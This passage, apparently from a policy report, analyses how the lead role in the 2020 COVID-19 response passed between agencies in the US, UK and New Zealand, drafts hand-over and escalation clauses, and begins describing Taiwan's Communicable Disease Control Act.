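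Moving coordination to FEMA was probably right. FEMA's officials had an interest in saying so, but several HHS officials agreed. Yeskey said that HHS could not coordinate the Department of Education, whereas FEMA had the experience and tools for this kind of work. Steve Adams, who ran the national stockpile, said that after the change urgent requests went through one FEMA centre instead of several layers of approval. It is harder to say how much difference the change made. Gaynor's claim about what would have happened under HHS cannot be tested, and FEMA took over within days of the first disaster money and a very large relief law. That money would have brought some of the improvement whichever agency led.

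Most of the damage came from how late and informally the lead role changed hands. Xochitl Torres Small, who chaired a House oversight subcommittee, complained that FEMA had taken over more than six weeks after the task force was created, which put the agency at a disadvantage. California's emergency services director praised FEMA's work but noted that it had started late. Better planning could have dealt with both the delay and the informality.

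### Writing a hand-over clause

A plan could instead avoid hand-overs by naming FEMA as the lead from the start. Riecker thinks FEMA should always lead or co-lead in large disasters. The International Association of Emergency Managers asked Biden to make it the lead agency for all hazards, but a wider coalition that made a similar proposal could not agree, because at least one member wanted public health officials to lead in a pandemic. But most outbreaks stay small and medical, and nobody knows at the start which ones will not. A plan can leave small outbreaks to the health department if it also specifies how the lead moves when an outbreak grows.

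A hand-over clause should answer five questions: what triggers a change, who decides, what transfers, what stays, and how everyone else finds out. It should also say how the lead goes back. For an American pandemic plan with HHS as lead, it might read:

1. HHS and FEMA review the lead within one day if three states have declared emergencies over the same outbreak, or if the president has made a Stafford Act declaration.
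2. They send the president a joint written recommendation, and the president decides within two more days. If no decision comes, HHS remains the lead.
3. If FEMA takes over, it receives on the same day the supply, data and testing teams, each with one named head. It also receives the authority to release the stockpile and a single list of every open request from a state.
4. HHS keeps medical guidance and quarantine, and has a say in where medical supplies go. White House instructions to any team go through the head of the joint command.
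5. The White House sends one dated notice to all departments, governors and response staff, and states which earlier instructions it replaces.
6. The lead returns to HHS by the same steps, once both agencies agree in writing that HHS can staff the work.

Washington State declared an emergency on 29 February 2020, California on 4 March and New York on 7 March. Under this draft, the review would have started by 8 March and the president would have had to decide by 10 March, nine days before FEMA actually took over. If the Stafford Act declaration of 13 March had been the only trigger, the deadline would have been 16 March, saving only three days, although the lists and the notice would still have been worth having.

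The test also shows a fault in the draft. If the president had handed the lead to FEMA on 10 March without making a Stafford Act declaration, he would have put FEMA in charge without giving it the money, as the pandemic plans had done with HHS. The recommendation in step 2 should therefore also cover whether to declare an emergency.

Steps 3 and 4 need documents that lawyers can draft years ahead. An annex to the plan could have held unsigned drafts of the 5 April stockpile agreement and the transfer of powers under the Defense Production Act. Under step 4, Azar would have known on 20 March whether a view on New York's masks counted as a suggestion or a vote. Under step 5, staff in the operations room would have had a notice cancelling the line in the 13 March declaration that named HHS as lead.

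A trigger chosen in hindsight is bound to fit the case it came from. Before adopting this one, planners should test it on the 2009 influenza pandemic and Zika to see whether it would have started a review while HHS was coping. A false alarm would do fairly little harm, because a review does not by itself change the lead agency.

The president could ignore the clause, as Trump could have in March, but the officials at the whiteboard would still have had a list to work from, and a better one if they had practised. GAO's *Lessons Can Help Agencies Better Prepare for Future Emergencies* (2024) advises agencies to define roles in their response plans and to exercise those plans before an emergency. A hand-over is easy to add to an exercise. Halfway through, the organisers tell the supporting agency that it now leads, and the next morning they check who is still taking orders from the old lead.

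## Dividing authority between national and state governments: the US governors

In 2020 governors decided on closures, limits on gatherings and stay-at-home orders because American states hold the police power, a general authority to protect health and safety. The Supreme Court recognised in 1905 that this power extends to quarantine. Neither HHS nor FEMA could have closed a school or restaurant in any state. The states were also responsible for hospital capacity, while the federal government controlled the borders, the national stockpile, the authorisation of tests and disaster funding. Both levels could impose quarantine, so Riverside County was able to quarantine a passenger at March Air Reserve Base before CDC did.

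The Constitution largely settles who can close schools, so planners can do little to change that. They have far more choice over who buys and distributes scarce goods, but the plans of 2020 were vague about it.

### Governors closed schools before the White House acted

The first report of the virus spreading within an American community came on 26 February. Adolph, Amano and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic Politics*, recorded when each state announced five kinds of restriction. They found that no state announced any until 10 March, and that most then did so within days of each other. By 15 March, 34 states had closed their schools or advised districts to close them. The White House made its first broad attempt to slow the spread nationwide on 16 March, 55 days after the first confirmed American case, according to the staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

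California announced the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March. Illinois and New York followed on the 20th and New Jersey on the 21st. By 6 April, 38 states had issued such orders, five had only advised people to stay at home, and seven had no statewide order.

Neighbouring states sometimes responded quite differently to the same threat. Tennessee reported its first case on 5 March and Kentucky on 6 March. Kentucky's Democratic governor, Andy Beshear, declared an emergency at once and closed bars and restaurants on 16 March. Tennessee's Republican governor, Bill Lee, took a week to declare an emergency and closed bars and restaurants on 22 March.

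### Who could reopen a state

On 13 April two groups of governors announced that they would coordinate when to lift their orders. California, Oregon and Washington formed one group, and Colorado and Nevada joined it two weeks later. New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Rhode Island formed the other, which Massachusetts soon joined. Seven Midwestern governors made a similar agreement on 16 April.

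The western pact committed its members to little. According to *California, Oregon & Washington Announce Western States Pact* (Governor of California, 2020), each state was "building a state-specific plan". The governors agreed that the spread must slow before any large-scale reopening, but had not yet chosen how to measure this. The northeastern group took on a harder task. According to the State of Connecticut (2020), a health expert, an economic development expert and the governor's chief of staff from each state would write a "fully integrated regional framework", because the states shared one regional economy. These announcements are good evidence of what the governors wanted, but they do little to show that either group affected when any state reopened.

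President Trump had argued for weeks that states should lead the response. He reversed himself on the day of the two announcements, according to *Trump claims he has 'total' authority over reopening economy* (Colvin, Miller and Mulvihill, 2020). When a journalist asked whether the pacts undermined him, he answered that the president "calls the shots" and that states "can't do anything without the approval" of the president (transcript, The American Presidency Project). The governors who told him otherwise included Chris Sununu of New Hampshire, a Republican, and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, a Democrat.

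The governors had a much stronger legal case. Two weeks earlier, the National Governors Association had advised them in *Scope of Federal Authority to Alter State Responses to COVID-19* (2020) that no recognised constitutional or statutory power let the president override their health orders. The Congressional Research Service reached nearly the same conclusion in a legal briefing that May. A president's authority must come from Congress or the Constitution. The emergency statutes allow federal quarantines, aid and priority contracts, but none appears to allow a president to cancel state orders wholesale. Presidents also have no history of doing so, and courts would look for such a history before finding an inherent power.

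Washington did have some narrower options:

- **Critical industries.** If the president used the Defense Production Act to open one, that would probably override a state order closing it.
- **Legislation.** Congress could probably give businesses a right to reopen. It could not order the states to lift their own restrictions, because the Constitution bars the federal government from "commandeering" states to carry out federal policy.
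- **Money.** Congress can attach conditions to grants if they are clear, related to the grant's purpose and not coercive. The Supreme Court has allowed a condition that put less than half of one percent of a state's budget at risk, and struck down one that threatened more than ten percent.

Three days after claiming total authority, Trump told the governors "You're going to call your own shots", according to a recording obtained by the Associated Press (Miller, Suderman and Freking). The White House's *Opening Up America Again* guidelines of 16 April proposed reopening in three phases after meeting criteria such as a 14-day fall in cases or in the share of tests that were positive. States could apply the guidelines "at governors' discretion".

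That part of the guidelines returned the decision to the states, which already had legal authority over it. The part that mattered more in practice listed testing and contact tracing as core state responsibilities, along with the ability to "quickly and independently supply" enough protective equipment for a surge. Three days later, the national stockpile sent out the last of the equipment it held for the states.

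### Why states moved at different times

The usual argument for leaving closures to governors is that governors can fit them to local conditions. If governors did so in March 2020, states with more cases should have acted noticeably sooner.

Adolph and colleagues tested this with data on all 50 states from 26 February to 23 March. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor raises or lowers the chance that a state that has not yet announced a measure will do so on a particular day. The model included confirmed cases, population density, income per head, what neighbouring states had done and the governor's party.

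The governor's party had the largest effect on timing. Other things equal, Republican governors were 49.7% less likely than Democrats to announce a given measure on any particular day, a delay of about two days. Sparsely populated states acted about a day later than dense ones. The number of confirmed cases made little difference, with a state that had four cases acting less than half a day later than one with 426. The party effect remained when the researchers controlled for the state's 2016 vote for Trump, its Fox News audience and more than a dozen other factors, one at a time.

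I would not rely on the exact figure of 49.7%, because the sample is small (fifty governors over four weeks) and the 95% interval runs from 24% to 68%.

The study is also observational, so party may partly stand for something the model left out. Kentucky offers a cleaner comparison. Courtemanche, Garuccio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Chance elections, social distancing restrictions, and KENTUCKY's early COVID-19 experience* that Beshear had beaten the Republican incumbent in an extremely close election, while Republicans easily won every other statewide race. It is therefore hard to attribute Kentucky's early closures to a Democratic electorate, though Kentucky is only one state.

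Governors may have responded weakly to case numbers because of limited testing rather than indifference. By 29 February, CDC had tested fewer than 1,200 people, after its first test kits failed. Governors could not fit their orders to local outbreaks that nobody had measured, so the federal testing failure removed much of the benefit of leaving closures to the states.

Other studies found the same pattern, with gaps of different lengths. Fowler, Kettler and Witt (2020) found that Democratic governors issued emergency declarations and stay-at-home orders three to four days earlier than Republican governors. Eckart (2020) reported a gap of nearly 30 days for indoor mask mandates, based on later work at the University of Washington, where Adolph's team is based.

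The harm from these delays is much less clear. Adolph and colleagues suggest that waiting two days could raise the peak number of cases by 17% to 59%, but they calculate this by compounding assumed daily growth of 8% to 26% and assuming that the measures work fully. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies*, a study of all the states up to July 2022, found no statistically significant link between the governor's party and death rates.

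Five of the ten states with the lowest death rates in *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* had Republican governors, but states that voted more heavily for Trump in 2020 had more infections and deaths. The study period includes the vaccination campaign, so these results do not rule out harm from early delays.

A single national decision would not necessarily have been faster. In March 2020 the White House would have made that decision, and it moved only after 34 states had acted on schools. Leaving closures to governors gave the country some protection against a slow president, but it also meant that states with slow governors acted late.

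### Fifty buyers for the same masks

States had little choice but to bid against each other for supplies. On 31 March Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York compared buying ventilators to bidding on eBay against every other state, and said FEMA had then joined the bidding and driven up the price. The federal government signed no large contract for protective equipment until 21 March. Deliveries began only in May, and that month's came to less than 2% of the 598 million N95 respirators on order. Supplies from the federal stockpile often went to the wrong places. In March New York received about a fifth of the surgical masks it requested, while Wyoming received over 1,000% more N95 respirators than it had asked for.

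Maryland's governor, Larry Hogan, a Republican who chaired the National Governors Association, arranged to buy 500,000 tests from LabGenomics, a South Korean company, for $9 million plus $464,369 for shipping. They arrived in April. The Maryland Office of Legislative Audits' *Review of Procurement of Certain COVID Tests* (2021) reported that the state had not made sure that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised the tests before they shipped, and that one laboratory found they were likely to produce more false negatives. Maryland bought 500,000 replacements in May, which brought the total cost to about $12 million, and sent almost all of the original tests back unused in June. The auditors found no proper contract and could not establish who had chosen the supplier.

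Hogan called the audit "complete nonsense" and said the state had used all the kits, according to MyMCMedia's *‘Complete Nonsense’*. His claim about the kits is nearly true of the replacements, but not of the first batch. Maryland used 92% of the replacements, according to Maryland Matters' *Auditor*, a news report on a follow-up audit. The tests in the first batch had cost almost $19 each, more than some already on sale in the United States, according to The Nation Thailand's *Hogan's first batch of coronavirus tests from South Korea were flawed*.

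In Hogan's favour, tests were scarce everywhere that April, and buying abroad could add to the American supply, whereas outbidding New Jersey for masks only moves them from one state to another. But Maryland's officials were checking a foreign test in a hurry while also buying nearly everything else. The Maryland Office of Legislative Audits counted 848 emergency purchases, worth about $1.7 billion, between March 2020 and May 2021, and every other state needed people who could do the same work.

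By August Hogan and the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity, had negotiated a joint effort by states to buy rapid tests. It began with seven states and grew within two weeks to ten, half of them led by Republicans. Each state planned to buy 500,000 tests. On 19 August the states were still in "active discussions" with the two manufacturers, according to MedTech Dive (2020). In September Maryland bought 250,000, half its planned share, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Governor Hogan Announces Purchase of 250,000 Rapid Antigen Tests* (2020). The compact was a sound idea because its members no longer had to bid against each other, but they could still end up bidding against the other 40 states. It also came more than five months after the virus began spreading in American communities, although lawyers could have drafted the agreement years before.

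### Did governors fill a vacuum?

Journalists often described the governors as stepping in where the federal government had failed. CNN (2020) wrote that the states had formed the testing compact "in the absence of a national plan", and CIDRAP's *Governors cooperate on COVID-19 testing plan* (2020) used almost the same words about federal testing strategy.

The opposing view is that states were filling the role they had always had in American plans, under the arrangement that Lee and colleagues call "bottom-up". John Cohen, a former homeland security official, defended this arrangement in Lincoln Daily News' *Trump has little power to restart U.S. economy*, arguing that local officials usually understand best what is happening to people in their states.

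The opposing view is mostly right about closures. Governors were using powers they had always held, although earlier federal advice would have helped them. The journalists were closer to the truth about tests and supplies, because the bottom-up system also promises federal support once a state cannot cope. By mid-April Trump had declared major disasters in all 50 states, which meant accepting that none could cope alone, so it made little sense to tell them that same month to supply themselves.

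The system also depends on help from unaffected states. After a hurricane, other states have spare generators and crews, but in a pandemic the states all want the same ventilators in the same week, and only the federal government can see all the requests and decide between them.

### Deciding which tasks need one national answer

A planner can sort most tasks by asking whether one state's choice leaves less for the others. If it does, as when states buy masks from a limited supply, someone has to decide for the whole country. If it does not, and the right answer depends on local conditions that the state can observe, as with where to put testing sites, it is usually better for each state to decide.

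Closures are harder because the right date varies from place to place but infections cross state lines. The CDC warned in 2007 that uncoordinated measures could cost as much as coordinated ones and achieve far less. Since the federal government cannot simply order closures, the practical approach is for states to agree beforehand on what to measure and what level should prompt action, with each governor keeping the final decision. The federal government could fund this work through preparedness grants and, within the limits the courts have set, make it a condition of receiving them.

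The main objection to national decisions is that a mistake affects every state. CDC's faulty test kits held back all of them, and states that had relied on federal mask contracts would have waited until May. A plan should therefore give the national buyer a deadline. For example, if it has placed no large orders within 14 days of a public health emergency declaration, the states should start buying jointly under an agreement they have already signed. In 2020 that deadline would have fallen on 14 February, five weeks before the first large federal contract. States would have known that nobody was buying for them, though they might still have hesitated because HHS was then reporting no known immediate problems with medical supplies.

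For a pandemic, the resulting assignments might look like this:

| Task | Who decides | Who buys or pays | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing and reopening schools and businesses | Each governor, using measures agreed with neighbouring states | The state, with federal disaster money for eligible costs | A regional council on timing, the courts on legal limits |
| Authorising tests | FDA | The manufacturer pays for its application | The health secretary |
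| Buying scarce supplies | The federal lead agency | The federal government, or states jointly once the deadline passes | The head of the joint federal command |
| Dividing scarce supplies among states | The joint federal command, using a published measure of need | The federal government | One named official, who answers appeals within two days |
| Running test sites and tracing contacts | Each state | The state, with federal disaster money | The state health officer |
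| Restricting entry from abroad | The president | The federal government | The courts |

The last column is the easiest to leave blank. In the spring of 2020 there was no clear answer to put in it, and some states that felt neglected went straight to the White House. A named official with two days to reply could have asked why North Dakota was receiving respirators it had never requested, though that official would not have produced more of them for New Jersey.

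## Deciding when the head of government takes over: the United Kingdom

In England, the choice of who would lead was between parts of central government, because there were no governors who could close schools while the national government hesitated. The lead passed from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) to the prime minister in early March 2020. The centre of government then took until the end of May to build an organisation that could support him.

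### January and February: the health secretary in the chair

COBR, the central crisis committee, first met about the virus on 24 January. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired the meeting because DHSC was the lead department. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired none of the first five meetings. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the February half-term holiday.

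Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) that Johnson should have been chairing COBR by 18 February, 13 days before he did. The report covers how the four UK governments took their main decisions.

Hancock told the Inquiry that his department was doing work that other departments or the centre of government should have done. This account serves his interests as a former health secretary, because it moves some of the blame from his department to the wider system. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his evening notes that in January Hancock was "desperate to own & lead" the response. The two accounts could both be true, because Hancock may have wanted to lead a response that was too large for his department.

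The Inquiry criticises DHSC more harshly for what it told everyone else. Testing was so limited that ministers could not see how far the virus had spread, and according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, "misleading assurances" from DHSC made this worse. Johnson was also optimistic that the virus would come to nothing, and busy with other priorities. He was therefore relying largely on DHSC to tell him whether it was coping, and a department that wants to keep the lead is a poor source on that question.

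### March: the prime minister takes over, and COBR is too small

Johnson chaired COBR for the first time on 2 March, after public criticism of his absence. From then on he took the main strategic decisions. The lead department model "fell away", in Hallett's words, though no document recorded the change.

COBR was designed for short emergencies. Mark Sedwill, the cabinet secretary (the country's most senior civil servant), came to think it could not manage a response by the whole government. His deputy, Helen MacNamara, recorded worries that the wrong people were in the meetings, that No 10 was acting without ministers, and that several groups were having the same discussion. Officials had no larger structure ready to switch to.

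On 13 March Sedwill advised Johnson to set up four ministerial groups, and they started work three days later. Hancock chaired the group on health, and Michael Gove, the minister for the Cabinet Office, chaired the one on public services. Rishi Sunak, the chancellor of the exchequer, chaired the group on the economy, and Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, chaired the one on international matters. All four also attended a daily meeting with Johnson at 9.15. Formally, COBR still made the strategic decisions, but Thomas finds that the daily meeting had become dominant by May.

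The full Cabinet had little part in any of this. COBR decided on the first lockdown on 23 March, and the Cabinet discussed it only after Johnson had announced it on television. Thomas understands that Sunak was not at that COBR meeting, although a lockdown would need the largest wage support scheme in the country's history.

The Inquiry thinks the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cites modelling in which this would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July. Not all of those deaths should be attributed to the late change of lead. Johnson had been chairing COBR for three weeks by 23 March, so having the prime minister in the chair evidently did not make the government act quickly.

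### Why the four groups lasted only ten weeks

The groups had two design faults. Dividing one emergency into four subjects gave them overlapping remits, and ministers interfered in each other's work. The more damaging fault was that each group's chair ran a department whose work the group was supposed to check.

In March Munira Mirza, who ran the No 10 policy unit, warned Gove that DHSC was overwhelmed. But Hancock chaired the health group, which left little opportunity to examine whether his department could deliver ventilators and protective equipment. By April people in No 10 and the Cabinet Office could see problems in DHSC that the group had not revealed. Gove later agreed that there was a danger in letting a department "mark its own homework". Christopher Wormald, DHSC's top official, also accepted that the groups lacked independence.

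Johnson saw the groups as an attempt to delegate, and said it failed because so many decisions were difficult and sensitive enough to come back to him anyway. When he fell seriously ill in April, Raab deputised and formed a "Quad" with Gove, Hancock and Sunak. Thomas counts this as a success on balance, but points out that it depended on Johnson having nominated a deputy and on everyone involved behaving with restraint. A plan that provides for the head of government to take over should also name who stands in if they become too ill to work.

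The Quad kept meeting after Johnson returned in late April and decided how England would leave lockdown. Ministers asked the Cabinet to approve the recovery plan one day before they published it.

### From late May: a taskforce and two committees

MacNamara and Martin Reynolds, Johnson's principal private secretary, reviewed the arrangements in May. They recommended replacing the four groups with two Cabinet committees, copied from the ones that had prepared for leaving the European Union without a deal. Gove usually chaired the operations committee, Covid-O, which first met on 29 May. Johnson chaired the strategy committee, Covid-S, which first met on 4 June. A new Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office served as secretariat to both, commissioning their papers and combining analysis from across departments.

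This structure lasted until September 2022. Most witnesses preferred it to the four groups, and so do Hallett and Thomas. Departments now had to answer to a chair from outside, and one team was responsible for comparing the health, economic and social effects.

The new committees still left people out. Covid-O decided on England's second lockdown, and the Cabinet heard a few hours before the public did, when newspapers were already discussing the decision. Johnson and Sunak told the Inquiry that the Cabinet took the key decisions, but Gove admitted that it was sometimes brought in "too little, too late", and the dates support his account. MacNamara, who had helped to design the committees, thought the smaller group missed the balancing arguments that other ministers and their officials would have made. Ministers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had attended the four earlier groups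 but were less involved in the new committees.

The better structure did not produce better decisions straight away either. Thomas describes May to December 2020 as confused. DHSC wanted to limit infections, the Treasury wanted to reopen the economy, and the centre of government was not strong enough to make them agree. In August the Treasury subsidised restaurant meals, which did not fit the scientific advisers' view of the risk of a second wave. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government ignored warnings that autumn and imposed restrictions that were too weak.

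The taskforce's reputation rests mostly on the February 2021 plan to lift restrictions in four steps. Thomas rates it highly, but notes that a vaccine was available by then, so DHSC and the Treasury no longer wanted opposite things. That makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the taskforce.

### Disorder at the centre

The Inquiry found "a toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of the UK government. Thomas had already described a No 10 with competing sources of power, under a prime minister who told different people different things and reversed settled decisions. Staff rotas broke down for weeks or months at a time. For a while No 10 officials were not allowed to speak to the Cabinet Office or ask it for work, although most of the crisis machinery was there. Thomas wrote without seeing the other witnesses' statements, so their similar evidence gives this account some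 independent support.

The culture affected what the government noticed. MacNamara said that hardly any women attended the main meetings, and those who did were often in the back row or on Zoom with their screens off. She linked this to specific gaps, such as how little the government considered what lockdown would do to victims of domestic abuse. Johnson conceded that too many meetings were "too male dominated" but denied that the government had made decisions without considering women.

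MacNamara also said she had to stop a proposal to experiment by reopening schools under varying conditions without telling people why the conditions differed. She objected more to the secrecy than to the trial. With the Cabinet sidelined, advisers who knew little about government could turn an idea into policy before many people had examined it.

Hallett suggests that if Johnson had used the Cabinet properly, he might have found decisions easier and acted sooner. It is plausible that he would have found them easier, but the Welsh experience makes it doubtful that he would have acted sooner. The Welsh Cabinet was fully engaged and mostly decided by consensus. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October 2020 that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" began 18 days later, on 23 October. Wider discussion is worth having because it catches mistakes, but it does not seem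 to save time.

### Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast waited for London

Health is devolved, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own public health powers, much as American states do. Unlike the many governors who acted before the White House, the devolved governments mostly did not act before London. The Inquiry found that they were "too reliant on the UK government to lead the response".

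Scotland activated its crisis meeting on 29 January and Wales convened its equivalent on 4 February, but Northern Ireland waited until 16 March. More than 800 of its civil servants had trained to staff a crisis hub in case the UK left the European Union without a deal, but by 17 March only one person had volunteered to work in the hub during the pandemic. It opened on 26 March, three days after the lockdown announcement.

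Some of this reliance was reasonable. Thomas notes that the devolved governments depend on London for much of their finance, and the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people who could not work, was a UK scheme. A first minister who closed businesses alone in early March would have had no comparable way to support the workers affected. But the reliance also meant that when the UK government was slow, little elsewhere in the UK made up for the delay.

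The four governments' responses diverged after the UK government stopped consulting the other three. On 10 May Johnson replaced "stay at home" with "stay alert" for the whole country without asking the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments, and they refused to use the new slogan. If the centre of government takes over from a department, it also takes over that department's relationships with the other governments, and someone has to be responsible for maintaining them.

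### The case for abolishing the lead department

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the Inquiry's earlier report on the country's preparations, had already recommended abolishing the lead department model for whole-system emergencies. She gives four reasons:

1. The government allocates each risk to one department even if it could set off social and economic crises far outside that department's work.
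2. Coordinating every other department is too large a task for a department that also has its ordinary business to run.
3. Preparing for such an emergency involves trade-offs that the lead cannot settle. If DHSC wanted health checks built at the border, the Home Office would have to build them, and the Treasury might reasonably object to the cost.
4. Emergencies cross the UK's internal borders, so the body in charge must be able to coordinate with the devolved governments.

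Her alternative is the Cabinet Office, which can direct other departments because it acts with the prime minister's authority. It would monitor their preparations, help correct problems, and report failures to a committee of senior ministers.

The third reason is the strongest because it applies years before an emergency, when no prime minister is likely to be paying attention and a department that can only make requests will usually lose to one that controls the money. In her later report, Hallett extends the argument from preparing for an emergency to responding to one, and calls the model "fatally flawed" for COVID-19.

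### The case for keeping it

One objection is that departments hold the expertise and the memory of past failures. Thomas compares two outbreaks of foot and mouth disease. In 2001 the agriculture ministry detected the disease slowly, and by the time it responded, the disease had spread too far for its controls to contain. The government abolished the ministry. Its replacement, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), put the chief veterinary officer in command during outbreaks, kept its specialist staff, more or less protected their budgets, and held regular exercises, some required by law. When the disease escaped from a laboratory in 2007, Defra detected it and responded much more quickly.

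Thomas discloses that he later ran Defra's policy team for animal disease, so he may be inclined to think well of it. The 2007 outbreak also started very differently from the one in 2001, and neither was a whole-system emergency. Still, the comparison shows that a department learned from a disaster and remembered the lesson six years later. The Cabinet Office would probably find that harder, because it is what Thomas calls "fluid and flexible" and is reorganised to suit whoever holds power.

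The centre's record before 2020 was not good either. The Cabinet Office ran the national risk assessment, which underestimated the impact of a new coronavirus. Its Civil Contingencies Secretariat had no power to audit departments' plans, and in March 2019 it had 56 of its 94 staff working on a no-deal exit from the European Union. In July 2019 the government disbanded the ministerial committee that oversaw such risks. Hallett's proposals would fix some of these problems, but they would also give the job to an institution that had recently neglected it.

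Some of the best early decisions came from departments. The Treasury, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions quickly designed the furlough scheme together, with help from employers and unions. Thomas adds that their task was unusually clear, because the government had already decided to lock down for health reasons. Departments can evidently work well together in a crisis if someone else has set the aim.

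The failure in education, by contrast, was by a department that was not the lead and that nobody had checked. Its influenza plan dated from 2011 and assumed that schools would stay open. When ministers dropped that policy over a weekend in mid-March 2020, officials had no plan for closing schools. Thomas sees such gaps as one of the most serious problems of the response. Removing DHSC as lead department would not have produced a plan for closing schools, but a Cabinet Office team with the power to read the 2011 plan and send it back for revision might have.

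The two sides therefore disagree less than the word "abolish" suggests. Hallett would still need DHSC to plan for the health service and Education to plan for schools. She rightly wants to drop the idea that DHSC can own the whole risk.

The harder objection is that an earlier takeover would have given more influence to Johnson, who expected the virus to amount to nothing. If he had taken over on 18 February, the work would have moved to a No 10 that was already disorganised and had no taskforce to support it. Thomas thinks it was reasonable for Johnson not to attend COBR at the very start of the emergency, but also thinks the UK relies too heavily on the personal qualities of its prime minister.

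This is a good argument against moving everything to the centre in February, but a weak one against having the prime minister chair COBR. Chairing a meeting takes an hour or two, and it would have exposed Johnson to the evidence and to other departments' questions. Moving coordination of the whole response to the centre takes staff, a working rota and a team that can weigh one department's advice against another's. Johnson began chairing COBR on 2 March, and the team was in place nearly three months later. A plan could have prepared for both in advance.

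### New Zealand's similar change

New Zealand also moved the lead away from its health ministry. The Ministry of Health was the lead agency at first, but in March 2020 the government activated its national crisis centre and appointed a senior public servant, John Ombler, as controller of the all-of-government response. Later that year, a COVID-19 group in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet took on coordination.

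New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry, in its first report of November 2024, recommended that a central agency coordinate preparation for pandemics and other national risks. The recommendation is close to Hallett's proposal, although New Zealand had handled 2020 far better than the UK. Its lockdown began on 25 March, two days after Johnson announced the UK's, but New Zealand had not yet recorded a death.

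The takeover does not explain that difference. New Zealand is remote, its outbreak started later, and it could close its border more easily. But the comparison does show that a health ministry can lose the lead even in a response that goes well. Despite their very different results, both governments found that they needed the centre of government to lead and had to set up new arrangements during the emergency.

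### Signs that a department should give up the lead

Thomas suggests that a prime minister should step in when a crisis needs the whole government, when the public needs a signal about who is in charge, or when the department is not "gripping" the problem. These are sensible grounds, but they are matters of judgement, and in February 2020 Johnson would probably have judged that none applied. A plan needs signs that an official can check:

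- **Most of the next measures belong to other departments.** Officials list the five strongest measures that advisers might recommend within a month, and count how many the lead can order. For DHSC in February 2020, closing schools, restricting travel and paying wages would all have counted against it.
- **Another department's plan contradicts the lead's advice.** The education plan of 2011 would have shown this as soon as anyone discussed closing schools.
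- **The lead cannot support an assurance with a number.** The centre asks how many tests the country can run each day, or how many weeks of protective equipment hospitals hold. If no figure arrives within a day, the assurance does not count.
- **The lead is doing other departments' jobs.** Hancock described this afterwards, but his officials could have reported it at the time.
- **The lead's own minister chairs the meeting that checks its work.** This calls for a new chair at once, even if the department is doing well.

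Any two of the first four should oblige a named Cabinet Office official to write to the prime minister within a day. Neither the lead department nor No 10 should be able to stop the letter, since in 2020 the department wanted to keep the lead and No 10 did not want to believe that a takeover was needed. The prime minister should then chair the next COBR meeting unless he or she refuses in writing. Coordination should move to the Cabinet Office once it has a taskforce with a named head and enough staff to work in shifts. The health department should keep responsibility for medical advice and the health service throughout.

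The first two signs depend on documents written before the virus appeared, so Johnson could have received the letter well before 18 February. The same test would probably have left Defra in charge of the response to the 2007 foot and mouth outbreak, because the department controlled most of the measures it needed and had rehearsed using them.

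## Writing the lead and its escalation into law: Taiwan and South Korea

No document recorded when the British health department lost the lead. In Taiwan the lead also rose quickly, from the head of the disease agency to the health minister in three days, but each step was numbered, dated and approved by the cabinet. South Korea went through four colour-coded alert levels and ended with its prime minister in charge. Politicians took over in both countries, as they did in Washington and London, but Taiwan and South Korea had worked out most of the steps before the virus appeared, and their disease agencies kept their own jobs after each one.

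### How SARS changed Taiwan's law

Taiwan improvised its response to SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 73 people there in 2003. The health department opened its own response centre on 17 March and invited other ministries to meetings. The cabinet, called the Executive Yuan, did not set up a committee with authority over all the ministries until 28 April. In *我國生物病原災害應變體系之探討*, a study of Taiwan's system for responding to biological disasters, Shiao, Lin and colleagues (2016) argue that this slow start weakened control of the outbreak and reduced public confidence in the government.

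In 2004 Taiwan rewrote its main law on infectious disease, the *Communicable Disease Control Act*. Under Article 17, the Ministry of Health and Welfare first judges whether an outbreak, at home or abroad, is serious enough to need other agencies' people and equipment. It then asks the cabinet for approval to open a Central Epidemic Command Center (CECC). One commander directs government bodies at every level, state enterprises, reservist organisations and civic groups, and can arrange support from the armed forces. Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC), an agency within the ministry, does the staff work. A fairly junior agency can run a national response because the commander's authority comes from the Act and the cabinet's approval.

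The details are in Taiwan CDC's *中央流行疫情指揮中心實施辦法* (2008), the regulations for the CECC. They date from December 2004, and the health department cut them from 37 articles to 15 in January 2008. Under these regulations:

- The commander can instruct other agencies to requisition property, call up people and pool equipment, within limits set by the Act.
- Other agencies send a deputy head or another named representative, and must prepare staff rotas and emergency contact lists.
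- Agencies working in the centre keep a daily log and write down orders, including those given by telephone.
- The commander asks the cabinet to dissolve the centre, and the agencies then send their records to the health ministry.

By contrast, HHS in 2019 could ask other departments for help but could not assign them work. The Taiwanese Act also gives each ministry its tasks in advance. The economics ministry handles the supply of protective equipment, the interior ministry handles entry and exit, and the transport ministry can requisition vehicles. Local governments must follow the health ministry's instructions, so they did not decide separately as the 50 US governors did.

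The English text of Article 17 seems to let the health ministry choose the commander once the cabinet has approved the centre, but Shiao and colleagues describe the cabinet as making the choice. In practice the cabinet's view has prevailed, but a country copying the law should state clearly who chooses.

The government also built a permanent base, the National Health Command Center. It opened on 18 January 2005, according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *The National Health Command Center* (2020).

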